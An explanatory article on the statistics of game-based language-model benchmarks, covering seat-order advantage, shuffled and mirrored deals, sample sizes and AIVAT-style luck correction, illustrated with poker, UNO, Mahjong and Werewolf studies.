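In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a model makes its choices by editing a program that plays for it. Poker is one of the six games. Two models compete for 15 rounds, each with its own program. Before a round, each model has up to 30 steps to read the records of past games and edit its code, and it remembers only what it has written into its files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of its rounds across the six games, but after a loss it won the next round less than a third of the time. Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to rethink a strategy that isn't working. Part of the drop must have a simpler cause, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a better program.

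Three of their models also took part in Game Arena's poker round-robin, and they finished in a different order:

| Model | Playing poker directly, Game Arena (bb/100) | Writing a poker bot, CodeClash (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +30 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | 1429 |

GPT-5 mini ranked last of ten models when it played directly, but second of eight, behind GPT-5, when it wrote a bot to play. For bot writing, Yang and colleagues rate it 152 points above o3, which means it should win about 70 percent of its contests against o3. The two rankings are only roughly comparable, because the opponents differed and each pair of models played only ten poker contests, but luck is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference in rank.

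In simple games, a program written by a language model can match the strongest models. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete game-playing programs for 16 one-player games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 when it reasoned at length about each move. Testing GPT-5.2 with and without long reasoning cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing. Lou and colleagues didn't try this with two-player games, where a program also has to account for what the opponent might do.

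## Seat order and first-player advantage

Even when every model plays through the same harness, one of them has to go first. Going first helps in UNO because the first player to run out of cards wins. If two players each need ten turns to empty their hands, the one who started wins. If organisers ignore this advantage, their results reflect seat order as well as skill.

### How a seat can look like skill

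Suppose models A and B play equally well at a game in which the first seat wins 55 percent of the time. If the organisers' software always puts A first, then over many games A will win about 55 percent and B about 45 percent, a gap of 10 points between equal players. If the models take turns to start, A wins 55 percent of its games in the first seat and 45 percent in the second, which averages 50 percent.

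Playing more games in the same seat order makes the problem worse. Over 100 games, luck can move A's win rate by about 10 points either way, so a careful reader wouldn't conclude much from a 55% win rate. Over 10,000 games, luck can move it by only about one point, so the same 55% looks like firm proof that A is better, even if the seat order caused it.

A fixed order can also hide a real difference. Say A is slightly stronger and wins 58 percent of its games when it starts and 48 percent when B starts. If B always starts, A looks like the weaker model. Alternation gives the right answer, and organisers who report the two halves separately also learn how much the seat is worth:

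skill edge = (58 + 48) ÷ 2 − 50 = 3 points

seat edge = (58 − 48) ÷ 2 = 5 points

This simple split assumes that the seat helps both models equally, which may not be true. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) reports that most language models' win rates differed by less than five points between moving first and moving second, but several models had larger gaps. Applying the same correction to every model would be wrong for those, whereas alternating seats gives each model an equal share of both.

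### The advantage in UNO

Romano Martinez and Roberts measured the first-player advantage by having identical programs play each other, with 10,000 games for each row of this table.

| Players | First seat wins | Second seat wins | Third seat wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random players | 51.04% | 48.96% | |
| Two rule-following players | 50.58% | 49.42% | |
| Three random players | 34.58% | 33.33% | 32.09% |
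| Three rule-following players | 34.38% | 33.69% | 31.93% |

The first seat does best every time, but not by much. With two players, the result for random players is barely outside the range luck could produce over 10,000 games, and the result for rule-following players is well within it. A larger simulation confirms the advantage for random play. In *Training a Deep Q-Network to Master Uno*, Alshehri ran 100,000 two-player games between random players, and the first player won 51,068. With three players, the gap of about 2.5 points between the first and last seats is too large to be luck.

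The language models that Romano Martinez and Roberts tested against a random player sat second, so the fair comparison for them was 48.96 percent rather than 50. To decide whether a model had really done better than a random player in its seat, they calculated

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) ÷ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*)

where *p̂* is the model's win rate, *p*₀ is the baseline of 0.4896 and *n* is the number of games. The result is the distance from the baseline in standard errors, the typical size of a chance deviation. They counted a model as better than random when z was above about 1.64.

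The correction changes the result for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which won 50.03 percent of its games with one style of prompt. That is no better than chance against a baseline of 50 percent, but against 48.96 percent z is 2.1, and the model passes. However, the formula treats the baseline as exact, when it is itself an estimate from 10,000 games. Allowing for the error in both figures lowers z to about 1.5, and the model fails. Alshehri's simulation implies 48.93 percent for the second seat, so the baseline was probably about right. Alternating seats would have made the estimate unnecessary, since equal players who alternate each win half their games on average.

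The best of these models beat its baseline by only 3.1 points, so a two-point gap between seats seriously distorts comparisons between models at that level. The gap matters much less when the models differ widely in strength. Alshehri trained a program to play UNO and matched it against three language models for 100 games each, without alternating seats. The program won 80 games against GPT-5.2 and 80 against Gemini 3 Flash, and lost 80 to Claude Opus 4.5. Seat order can't explain margins that large. They are also far wider than in the other UNO studies, perhaps because the models had only 50 tokens for each reply, too few for much reasoning.

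### Why neighbours matter

With two players, alternating seats only requires an even number of games. In Game Arena's chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have each model in a pair play 20 games as White and 20 as Black. In their poker, the models swap blinds after every deal, and they also swap seats when they replay the same cards.

With three or more players, the starting player can rotate. If five models sit in the order A, B, C, D, E and each starts one game in five, every model plays from every position equally often. But B still plays straight after A in every game, unless a Reverse card changes the direction.

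Sitting directly after A is a handicap in UNO if A plays its action cards well. Twenty of the 108 cards (the Skips, Draw Twos and Wild Draw Fours) make the next player lose a turn, and twelve of those also make that player draw cards. If A saves its Draw Twos until the next player is about to win, they will usually hit B, while D, two seats further on, is mostly safe from A. B will then finish lower than an equally good D, and rotating the starting player doesn't help.

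Romano Martinez and Roberts played 100,000 games with two copies of the same rule-following program in the first two seats and a random player in the third. The copy in the first seat won 36.38 percent of the games and the copy in the second won 35.00 percent. The gap is small, but too large to put down to luck over that many games. The first copy had the advantage of starting, but it also played straight after the random player, who played Draw Twos at random moments. The second copy played straight after a better opponent. We can't tell from these results how much starting first and following the random player each contributed to the gap, because the same copy did both.

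To balance who sits next to whom as well, organisers can use every circular order, which records who plays after whom but not who starts. With *n* players there are (*n* − 1)! circular orders. For five players, if A's seat is fixed, the other four can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Any of the five can start, so there are 24 × 5 = 120 complete seatings.

There is a cheaper option if only the immediate neighbours matter. Horsley and Lacaze-Masmonteil (2024), in *Completing the solution of the directed Oberwolfach problem with two tables*, give the background to a mathematical puzzle about dinner guests at round tables. With a single table, *n* − 1 seatings are enough to put each guest on the right of every other guest exactly once, except when there are four or six guests. For five players, four circular orders will do:

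- A, B, C, D, E
- A, C, E, B, D
- A, D, B, E, C
- A, E, D, C, B

Across the four seat orders, each player plays directly before every other player once. Letting each player start once in each order tak 20 games, instead of the 120 needed to cover every possible seating of the five players.

| Players | Rotation only | Rotation, with each player once after every other | All seatings |
|---|---|---|---|
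| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | Not possible | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 6 | Not possible | 720 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 3,628,800 |

The 20-game plan leaves some effects of seating unbalanced, such as which model sits two places after another and gets the turn when that model plays a Skip. An arena that already plans to play 1,200 games among five models can balance these too by using each of the 120 possible seatings ten times. Small arenas, and those with large tables, have too few games to do this and must choose which effects to balance.

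Many arenas also have more models than seats. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 entrants, each a model with its own software, at ten three-player strategy board games. Each entrant played each game 12 times, four from each seat, so all entrants had the same mix of seats. But the 48 matches per game covered fewer than 4 percent of the 1,320 ways to seat three of the 12 entrants, so an entrant's score still depends partly on which opponents it drew and where they sat.

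### How a fixed seating changed a ranking

The effect of fixed seating can be seen directly in Mahjong, a four-player game somewhat like Rummy, in which players draw and discard tiles to build a winning hand. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the program that won a 2022 Mahjong competition for AI systems play 557,056 games against copies of itself. The first seat won 26.19 percent of the games, and the others won 25.21, 23.85 and 22.45 percent in order of play.

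They then ranked the competition's four best programs in two ways. In one test, the programs played each of 1,024 sets of tiles 24 times, once in every possible seating. In the other, the programs kept the same seats and played each set of tiles once. The table gives the average score per game.

| Program | All 24 seatings | One fixed seating | Fixed seating, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
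| 1 | 0.835 | 3.323 | 2.323 |
| 2 | 0.215 | −0.048 | −0.448 |
| 3 | −0.422 | −1.705 | −0.605 |
| 4 | −0.627 | −1.570 | −1.270 |

With fixed seats, programs 3 and 4 changed places. Program 3 had the last seat, the worst one.

The last column shows a remedy that Wang, Li and colleagues borrowed from the board game Go, in which the player who moves second receives extra points. They subtracted 1.0 and 0.4 points per game from the first two seats and added 0.3 and 1.1 to the last two, to offset each seat's average gain or loss when the champion played itself. This adjustment restored the correct order. When they repeated the test with four other seatings, the order was right in all but one, where two programs had very close scores.

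But compensation did not restore the sizes of the gaps. Program 1 still scored 2.323 with compensation, nearly three times its score across all seatings. It may have had favourable neighbours or drawn good tiles, and a fixed compensation per seat corrects for neither. Organisers also need a strong player to work out the compensation, since weaker players may gain more or less from the same seat. For an arena of language models, changing the seats is simpler and depends on fewer assumptions.

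### Ten seats in the Vals poker benchmark

In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a no-limit hold'em benchmark, ten models play at one table for 100 hands per game. Chips carry over between hands, and a model that loses all its chips is out for the rest of the game. To set a baseline, Vals AI ran 10,000 hands, using ten deck seeds (numbers that fix the shuffles) and ten random seatings for each seed.

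The starting position hardly matters in this design, because the blinds move round the table and a model that survives all 100 hands plays from each betting position about ten times. The seating does decide who acts after whom, and in poker it helps to see what an opponent does before acting. Ten random seatings, out of 3,628,800 possible, balance this only roughly. A given model has about a 31 percent chance of never sitting directly before a given rival in any of the ten. If Vals AI drew new seatings for each seed, most pairs would sit next to each other in a given order between 5 and 17 times over the 100 games, which is better but still uneven. By the result about dinner guests, nine planned seatings would have placed every model directly before every other exactly once.

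Vals AI reports that the model that finished first in one seating went out early in another. However, the cards appear to go with the seats. In one example, different models held a pair of aces in seat 9 on the eighth hand of the same seed, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. A model that changes seats therefore seems to get new cards as well as new neighbours, so the change in its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

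Vals AI runs at least 50 games for each model that joins later. It reuses a fifth of the seeds from earlier games and puts the new model in an existing model's place, so that both play the same hands. For that fifth, the comparison is cleaner than with random seating.

### Speaking order in Werewolf

Players in a conversation game can gain or lose by speaking first. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes debates in which a strong language model and two weaker ones spoke in turn. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, its influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points higher and the group's answers were more accurate. The effect could differ in Werewolf, where players have reason to lie to each other, but speaking order probably has some influence there too.

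Game Arena's version of Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who choose someone to kill each night. The other six form the village team and don't know who the werewolves are. They include a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. Each day, the surviving players debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when they equal the remaining villagers in number.

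Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested four sets of rules before settling the final ones. For each set, Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight roles, under made-up names, in 500 games.

| Rule | Standard | No self-protection | Fixed order | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks and votes first | Random | Random | Always the same | Rotates |
| A tied vote | Removes a tied player at random | Removes a tied player at random | Removes nobody | Removes nobody |
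| Doctor may protect self | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player two nights running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Village win rate | 73.4% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points either way. Under the standard rules, the village had an easy plan in which the Seer announced their role at once and the Doctor protected them every night. The tests were meant to balance the two sides, and the final rules bring them much closer to even.

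These tests don't isolate the effect of speaking order. Stopping the Doctor from protecting themselves made no measurable difference. A drop of almost 12 points came when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fixed the order and changed the tie rule in the same step. The tie rule could easily be responsible, since a tied day vote now exiles nobody and the werewolves can still kill that night. In the last step, they replaced the fixed order with a rotating one and stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row. The resulting drop of about four points could be due to chance. Another 500 games with the balanced rules and a fixed order would separate the effects of these last two changes.

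Even that test might miss the effect that matters most for comparing models. If the first speaker were exiled more often, a model that often spoke first would look worse than it is, even if the village won equally often under both orders. Game Arena stores a full record of every game, so researchers could check this by counting how often players in each speaking position are exiled.

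## Shuffled decks, sample size and replaying the same deal

Balanced seating doesn't help a model that keeps getting bad cards. Giving everyone the same cards in every game would remove the luck of the deal but create a worse problem, so organisers shuffle the deck and work out how many games it takes for the luck to average out.

### Why a match needs fresh shuffles

Suppose an organiser shuffles one deck and uses that order for all 1,000 games between two equally good models, which never change seats. The deck happens to favour the first seat, which wins 90 percent of the time. The model in that seat wins about 900 games, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about two points. That margin applies only to this deck and seating, and with another deck the other model might have won the 900 games.

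A model can also learn the order of a fixed deck, and it is then no longer playing a game of imperfect information. It could learn the order during the match, if the arena lets it keep notes from game to game, or in training, because organisers often publish their records, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did with their poker hands.

In 2016, the organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition ran extra matches to separate the four best programs in one event, but accidentally used the same sequence of cards in every one. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explained to entrants that the deck seeds were 64-bit numbers, while the dealing software expected 32-bit ones. In a sense, Waugh wrote, the repetition left "an effective sample size of two" between the top programs. After the organisers replayed the matches with properly shuffled decks, Baby Tartanian8, a program from Carnegie Mellon University,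 moved from third place to first (Spice and Froelich, *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*).

### How many games a result needs

Score a game as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a model wins with probability *p*, the variance of its score, a measure of how much it jumps around, is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Over *n* games with separate shuffles, the standard error of the win rate is

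SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the result. A model that wins 55 percent of 400 games has a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from 50.1 to 59.9 percent, so an organiser could just about conclude that it is better than its opponent.

Planning for 400 games would still be a mistake. A model whose true win rate is 55 percent will score below 55 about half the time, and then the interval will include 50. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for question sets that allows for this, and it works for games too:

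*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gap²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a gap that really exists.

| Gap | Example | Games, if the two models play each other | Games for each model, if both play a third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% against 50% | about 200 | about 400 |
| 5 points | 55% against 50% | about 800 | about 1,600 |
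| 2 points | 52% against 50% | about 4,900 | about 9,800 |

When two models play each other and take turns starting, equal models would each win half the games, so only one win rate is uncertain. When each model plays a third player instead, both win rates are uncertain, and the variance of the difference doubles. In either case, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many games.

Many arenas play far fewer games than this. Qin and colleagues' UNO models each played 500 games against a random player. That is enough to tell a model from the random player if its win rate is about 6 points above 50 percent, but to tell two such models from each other, their win rates would have to differ by about 9 points.

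The formula also assumes a separate shuffle for every game. Suppose that half of all decks give the first seat a 90 percent chance and the other half give it 10 percent, and that two equal models play 1,000 games without changing seats. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's varying answers. With decks in place of questions, the split gives these standard errors:

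| How the organiser spends 1,000 games | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 decks, once each | 1.6 points |
| 100 decks, 10 times each | 4.1 points |
| 10 decks, 100 times each | 12.7 points |
| 1 deck, 1,000 times | 40 points |

Good questions are scarce, so writers of question sets often ask a model the same question several times. An arena can create a new deal just by shuffling, so it has little reason to repeat a deal with the players in the same seats.

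The expense comes from the models' replies. Li and colleagues put the cost at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands of poker for the models they tested, so 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each model in each set-up. They call this prohibitive. Organisers therefore have good reason to look for ways to learn more from each game.

### Three uses of a deck seed

An organiser who saves the deck seeds can deal the same cards again. People do this for three purposes, which are easy to mix up.

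**The same decks for every model.** When several models play the same opponent, the organiser can give them all the same set of decks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the benefit with school exams. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's exam and another scores 60 percent on last year's, last year's may simply have been easier. The same gap on a single exam is better evidence. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference between models A and B is

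Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov, the covariance, is large when the two models do well and badly on the same decks. With separate decks it is zero. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, make the same recommendation for games, provided that each player plays from every seat.

The set still has to contain many decks, chosen at random. Wang points out that repeating a test on the same items shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how its score would change with other items. When a new model arrives a year later, reusing the old decks makes the comparison more precise, but the model may have seen the published games in training.

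Two models can play the same deal twice, swapping seats and hands in between, so that each model plays both hands. Poker players call this duplicate format. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes its use in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where a player's score was what it won minus what its opponent won with the same cards in the same position.

In an example from *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), a human holds two aces against a computer's two kings, the second-best starting hand, and wins $5,000. When the computer holds the aces against another human's kings, it wins $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played well, but the computer is $5,000 ahead over both hands and seems to have played better.

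The example needs two humans because one person would remember the cards from the first game. In the 2015 contest that Ganzfried describes, four professionals worked in pairs, with partners playing the same deals from opposite sides in separate rooms. A language model can play both sides, as long as the harness starts the replay without a record of the first game.

An organiser may want to replay a whole match exactly, for instance to check a suspicious result. Fixing the deck seed isn't enough, because the players' choices also have to repeat. Goodman and colleagues used separate seeds for the game and for each player. When they fixed all of them, the games they checked played out identically.

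Their players were search programs, and this is much harder with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used models through the companies' public interfaces, with the default settings for this randomness. Wang calls fixing a model's random seed brittle because it works only with exactly the same model. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, because doing so changes how the model behaves and can even make the average score less certain. An organiser can use a deck seed to repeat the shuffle of a language-model match, but needs a saved record to see what happened in it.

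The same limit applies to shared decks and mirrored deals. The games match until one player does something different, and after that only the deck is the same. In hold'em the games still have a lot in common, because both players' private cards and the five shared cards are fixed whatever anyone does, although a fold may end the hand before all the shared cards appear. In UNO, an extra draw by one player changes which cards everyone takes from the pile afterwards, so the games can soon have little in common.

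In Game Arena, the replay also differs from the first play because the models read the earlier hands of the episode. In the fiftieth hand of the replay, a model holds the cards its opponent held the first time, but it has seen a different history and may have formed a different view of its opponent.

### Why mirroring reduces luck

Goodman and colleagues calculate the gain from mirroring for two equally good players, ignoring draws. Let *p* be the chance that the player in the first seat wins a particular deal, which might be 0.9 with very good cards and 0.1 with very bad ones.

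Model A sits first in the first game and wins with probability *p*. In the replay it sits second, with the cards its opponent had, and wins with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected number of wins over the pair is

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

whatever the deal was. A lucky deal therefore can't raise A's expected total. The only luck left is in how the two games play out, and each game contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all deals, which is what the E stands for, the variance of a mirrored pair is

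2E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Without mirroring, each game has a new deal and, if neither seat has an advantage overall, a variance of 0.25, so two games have a total variance of 0.50. Mirroring lowers that total by exactly twice the variance of *p* from deal to deal, which is the part due to the luck of the deal.

In the earlier example, *p* is 0.9 on half the deals and 0.1 on the others. In both cases *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so a mirrored pair has a variance of 0.18 instead of 0.50. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, and √(0.18 ÷ 0.50) is 0.6, so the interval shrinks to 60 percent of its former width. Getting the same precision as before takes only 36 percent as many games.

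Two equal models split 82 percent of these mirrored pairs one game each, and one of them wins both games in the other 18 percent. With separate shuffles, one model would win both games half the time, often just because it had good cards twice.

The gain from mirroring depends on how strongly the deal affects the result. If every deal gave both seats an even chance, *p*(1 − *p*) would always be 0.25 and mirroring would not reduce the variance. If the cards alone settled every game, equal models would each win one game of every pair and the variance would be zero. When the models aren't equal, the better one's advantage may be larger on some deals than on others, which adds some variance back.

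A mirrored pair counts as one measurement, so mirroring halves the number of data points, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Organisers must therefore calculate the standard error from the pair totals. If they treat 1,000 mirrored games as independent, they will understate the precision gained from mirroring. In the example above, they would report an interval of about 3.1 points either side, when the true figure is about 1.9.

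Comparing the spread of the pair totals with the variance of separately shuffled games shows how much the mirroring helped. Goodman and colleagues say that an organiser can't directly quantify this gain without knowing how *p* varies from deal to deal, but the spread of the pair totals already reflects that variation.

### The gain in real games

To see how much *p* varies in practice, Goodman and colleagues tested games from a library of tabletop games, playing each one 1,000 times on each of 200 seeds. The players were identical Monte Carlo tree search programs with 50 milliseconds per decision. The first player's win rate on a seed estimates *p* for that shuffle, and the researchers used the 200 estimates to calculate the variance that would remain after mirroring. They treat the gains as upper limits. The table's second column gives the range of win rates after they dropped the most extreme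 5 percent of seeds.

| Game | Range of the first player's win rate across seeds | Variance per game, separate deals | Variance per game, mirrored | Games saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 6 points | 0.247 | 0.247 | None |
| Dominion | 27 points | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% |
| Hearts | 52 points | 0.222 | 0.196 | 12% |
| Love Letter | 87 points | 0.250 | 0.218 | 13% |
| Sushi Go | 67 points | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% |
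| Poker | 99 points | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% |

Dots and Boxes is a pencil-and-paper game without cards or dice, so there is no luck of the deal to remove. Dominion and Sushi Go are modern card games. Dominion players reshuffle their decks many times, which may explain the small gain in that game.

A wide range of win rates across shuffles doesn't always mean that replaying the same deal saves much. In Love Letter, another modern card game, some shuffles almost guarantee a win for one seat, but they must be fairly rare, because the saving is only 13 percent. In poker, lopsided shuffles are common. Win rates cluster near 0 and 100 percent, and on some shuffles one seat can't win at all.

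Goodman and colleagues say that mirroring narrows the full width of the 95% interval for 1,000 games of poker from 6.2 points to 3.5, but a variance of 0.113 gives about 4.2. Their game was also unusual because each player started with only five big blinds, so a player often had everything at stake within a hand or two. In Game Arena, the models have 100 big blinds each and the score is the number of chips won. A good player then has more room to lose little with bad cards and win a lot with good ones, so there is no reason to expect the same 55 percent reduction in variance.

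The programs played Hearts with three players, so an average player wins a third of the games and the variance starts at ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.222. Mirroring a three-player game properly takes at least three games per deal, so that everyone holds each hand once. The two-game formula is therefore only a rough guide for Hearts.

Goodman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with players of five strengths, from random to 250 milliseconds of thinking time per decision. In most games the seed mattered more as the players got better, because good players win with strong hands that random players often waste. Hearts showed no clear trend, and they couldn't explain why. If language models follow the general pattern, mirroring will become more useful to arenas as the models improve.

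UNO wasn't among the games. The gain from replaying the same deal may be small there because the cards diverge quickly after a different move, but a few hours of computing with simple programs would give an estimate.

### Game Arena's 900,000 hands

Game Arena's poker hands all come from mirrored deals. For each pair of models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the decks for 10,000 deals in advance, and the models played every 100-hand episode twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each model played about 180,000 hands in all. The researchers note that mirroring reduces luck without eliminating it.

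The confidence intervals come from bootstrap resampling. A model has about 1,800 episodes on record. The computer picks 1,800 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the model's bb/100 for that selection. It does this many times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

They resampled whole episodes because hands in the same episode aren't independent. If a model decides early on that its opponent bluffs too much, the decision affects every hand that follows. Treating related results as independent makes a score look more precise than it is. Miller found the same problem in static benchmarks, including a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

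If the resampling draws the two halves of a mirrored episode separately, it ignores that a player dealt good cards in one half gets bad cards in the other, and the interval comes out too wide. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, describes an early contest that kept the halves together. Each pair of programs played 40,000 hands as twenty mirrored matches, each with two 1,000-hand halves. The programs started afresh after every half, and each mirrored match gave one result for estimating the variance.

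In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 won 47 bb/100 with an interval from 40 to 54, or 7 either side. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, which lets us work out how many hands a smaller result would need. To get an interval of 5 bb/100 either side, just narrow enough to separate a model that wins 5 bb/100 from one that breaks even, the organisers would need

180,000 × (7 ÷ 5)² ≈ 350,000 hands

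That is nearly twice as many hands as each model played. A test of 350,000 hands would still miss a true edge of 5 bb/100 about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time, the standard used in the earlier table, would take about 720,000 hands. At Li and colleagues' prices, that would cost $50,000 to $216,000 per model, not counting its opponents.

The number of hands needed depends on how a model plays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has an interval of 4 bb/100 either side, and the same calculation gives about 115,000 hands. Grok 4 has an interval of 12 bb/100 either side and would need about a million. Their styles probably explain much of the difference, because reraising builds bigger pots, which lead to bigger swings. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57 percent of the time, while Gemini did so 6 percent of the time and folded 44 percent.

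A match between four professionals and Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon, suggests that these figures are about right for heads-up poker. The professionals won by 9.16 bb/100 over 80,000 mirrored hands, and Ganzfried reports that this result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. The 95% interval must therefore have been about plus or minus 9 to 11 bb/100. With 180,000 hands it would have been plus or minus 6 to 7, close to the figure for GPT-5.2, even though the players had 200 big blinds each instead of 100.

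A model's result against one opponent is less certain than its total. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, a ninth of a model's total, so the interval for one pairing is about three times as wide. For GPT-5.2 it is roughly 21 bb/100 either side, so an edge of 10 bb/100 over one opponent could easily be luck. But by the same arithmetic, about 2,600 hands would have been enough to establish that GPT-5 mini, which lost 95 bb/100, was a losing player.

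Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that giving every pair the same number of hands is inefficient. They want to develop a scheduler that assigns fewer hands to lopsided pairings and more to close ones. This would help, but organisers who want to cut the total number of hands by a large factor have to calculate how much of each result was luck and subtract it.

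## Subtracting luck by calculation

Poker players already have a simple way to subtract luck. Suppose two players have each put their last 100 chips into the pot with one card to come, and the first player has an 80 percent chance of winning. That player will collect either 200 chips or nothing. To measure how well they played, an organiser can ignore the last card and credit the first player with 80 percent of the pot, or 160 chips. Neither player has a decision left to make, so the last card is no evidence of skill.

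Over many such hands, the player's actual winnings also average 160 chips. But on each hand they are either 200 or 0, with a standard deviation of 80 chips, while the credit is always 160.

### Control variates

The same trick works whenever the organiser can find a quantity Y that rises and falls with the luck in the result X, and whose average is known exactly. Statisticians call Y a control variate. The corrected result is

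X′ = X − (Y − E[Y])

In the all-in hand, Y is the amount the last card awards the player, and E[Y] is 160. If the player wins, X′ is 200 − (200 − 160) = 160. If the player loses, it is 0 − (0 − 160) = 160. The correction never changes the average result, because

E[X′] = E[X] − E[Y − E[Y]]
= E[X] − (E[Y] − E[Y]) = E[X]

Statisticians call a corrected score with this property unbiased, which means a player can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the scoring method.

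The proof doesn't require Y to be a good measure of luck, but a better measure reduces the variance more. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the remaining variance as 1 − ρ² times the original when an organiser scales the correction optimally, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. The correction removes only a quarter of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, and about 90 percent when it is 0.95.

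### The three parts of AIVAT

In most hands the players go on betting after a card falls, so no one knows exactly what the card was worth. An organiser has to estimate it with a value function, a rule that gives the expected result from any point in a hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, use such estimates in a method whose name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool". It has three parts:

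- **Cards.** For each card, the organiser takes the average estimate over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimate for the card that did. An older method, MIVAT, consists of this part alone.
- **Choices of a player whose strategy the organiser knows.** Good poker players vary their play at random, for instance by bluffing with a weak hand only some of the time. If the organiser knows the probabilities, a bluff that came at a bad moment is luck too, and the same kind of correction removes it.
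- **Hands the known player could have held.** The opponent can't see the known player's cards, so it would have acted the same way against any of them. The organiser can therefore average the result over all those hands, weighting each by how likely the player was to hold it and bet that way.

The score for a finished hand is

score = Σ π(*z*′)*v*(*z*′) ÷ Σ π(*z*′) + the sum of all corrections *k*

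Here *z*′ runs over the endings with the same betting and the same opponent's cards but different cards for the known player. *v* is the number of chips won, and π is the probability that the deal and the known player's choices lead there. Each card or choice adds a correction

*k* = Σₐ Σₕ π(*h*·*a*)*u*(*h*·*a*) ÷ Σₕ π(*h*) − Σₕ π(*h*·*o*)*u*(*h*·*o*) ÷ Σₕ π(*h*·*o*)

where *h* runs over the hands the known player could hold, *a* over the cards or actions that could have come next, and *o* is the one that did. *u* is the value function. The first fraction is the estimated value just before the card or choice, and the second is the value just after it. The opponent's own probabilities are the same for every *h*, so they cancel out, and the organiser doesn't need to know them.

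### One hand with numbers

A language model is playing poker against a program whose strategy the organiser knows. After the last shared card, each has 50 chips in the pot. The model checks. The program can then check, which ends the hand, or bet 100 chips. It is equally likely to hold a flush, which beats the model's hand, or a failed attempt at one, which loses. It always bets the flush, and it bluffs with the failed flush half the time. This time it bluffs, the model calls, and the program loses 150 chips.

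1. **Average over the hands.** With a flush, the program would have made the same bet and won 150. The flush has weight 1 and the bluff has weight 0.5, so the average is (1 × 150 − 0.5 × 150) ÷ 1.5 = +50.
2. **Correct for the bet.** Suppose the value function gives a flush +100 after a bet, and a failed flush −50 after either a bet or a check. Before the choice, the program's value is (1 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50) ÷ 2 = +25. After a bet it is (1 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) ÷ 1.5 = +50. The correction is 25 − 50 = −25, which brings the score to +25.
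3. **Correct for the last shared card.** Suppose the program's value, averaged over all the cards that could have come, was +10. This card raised it to +25, so the correction is −15 and the score is +10.

The program gets +10 for a hand in which it lost 150 chips, and the model gets −10. A full calculation would also correct for the earlier cards and bets. The next table repeats the first two steps for everything that could have happened after the last card.

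| What happened | Chips won | Average over both hands | Correction for the choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet with a flush, model called | +150 | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| Bet with a failed flush, model called | −150 | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| Bet with either hand, model folded | +50 | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| Checked with a failed flush | −50 | −50 | +75 | +25 |

The score is the same every time because the value function is accurate and the program bluffs at exactly the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for the model. If the model calls half the time, the program's actual winnings also average +25 chips, but their standard deviation is about 97.

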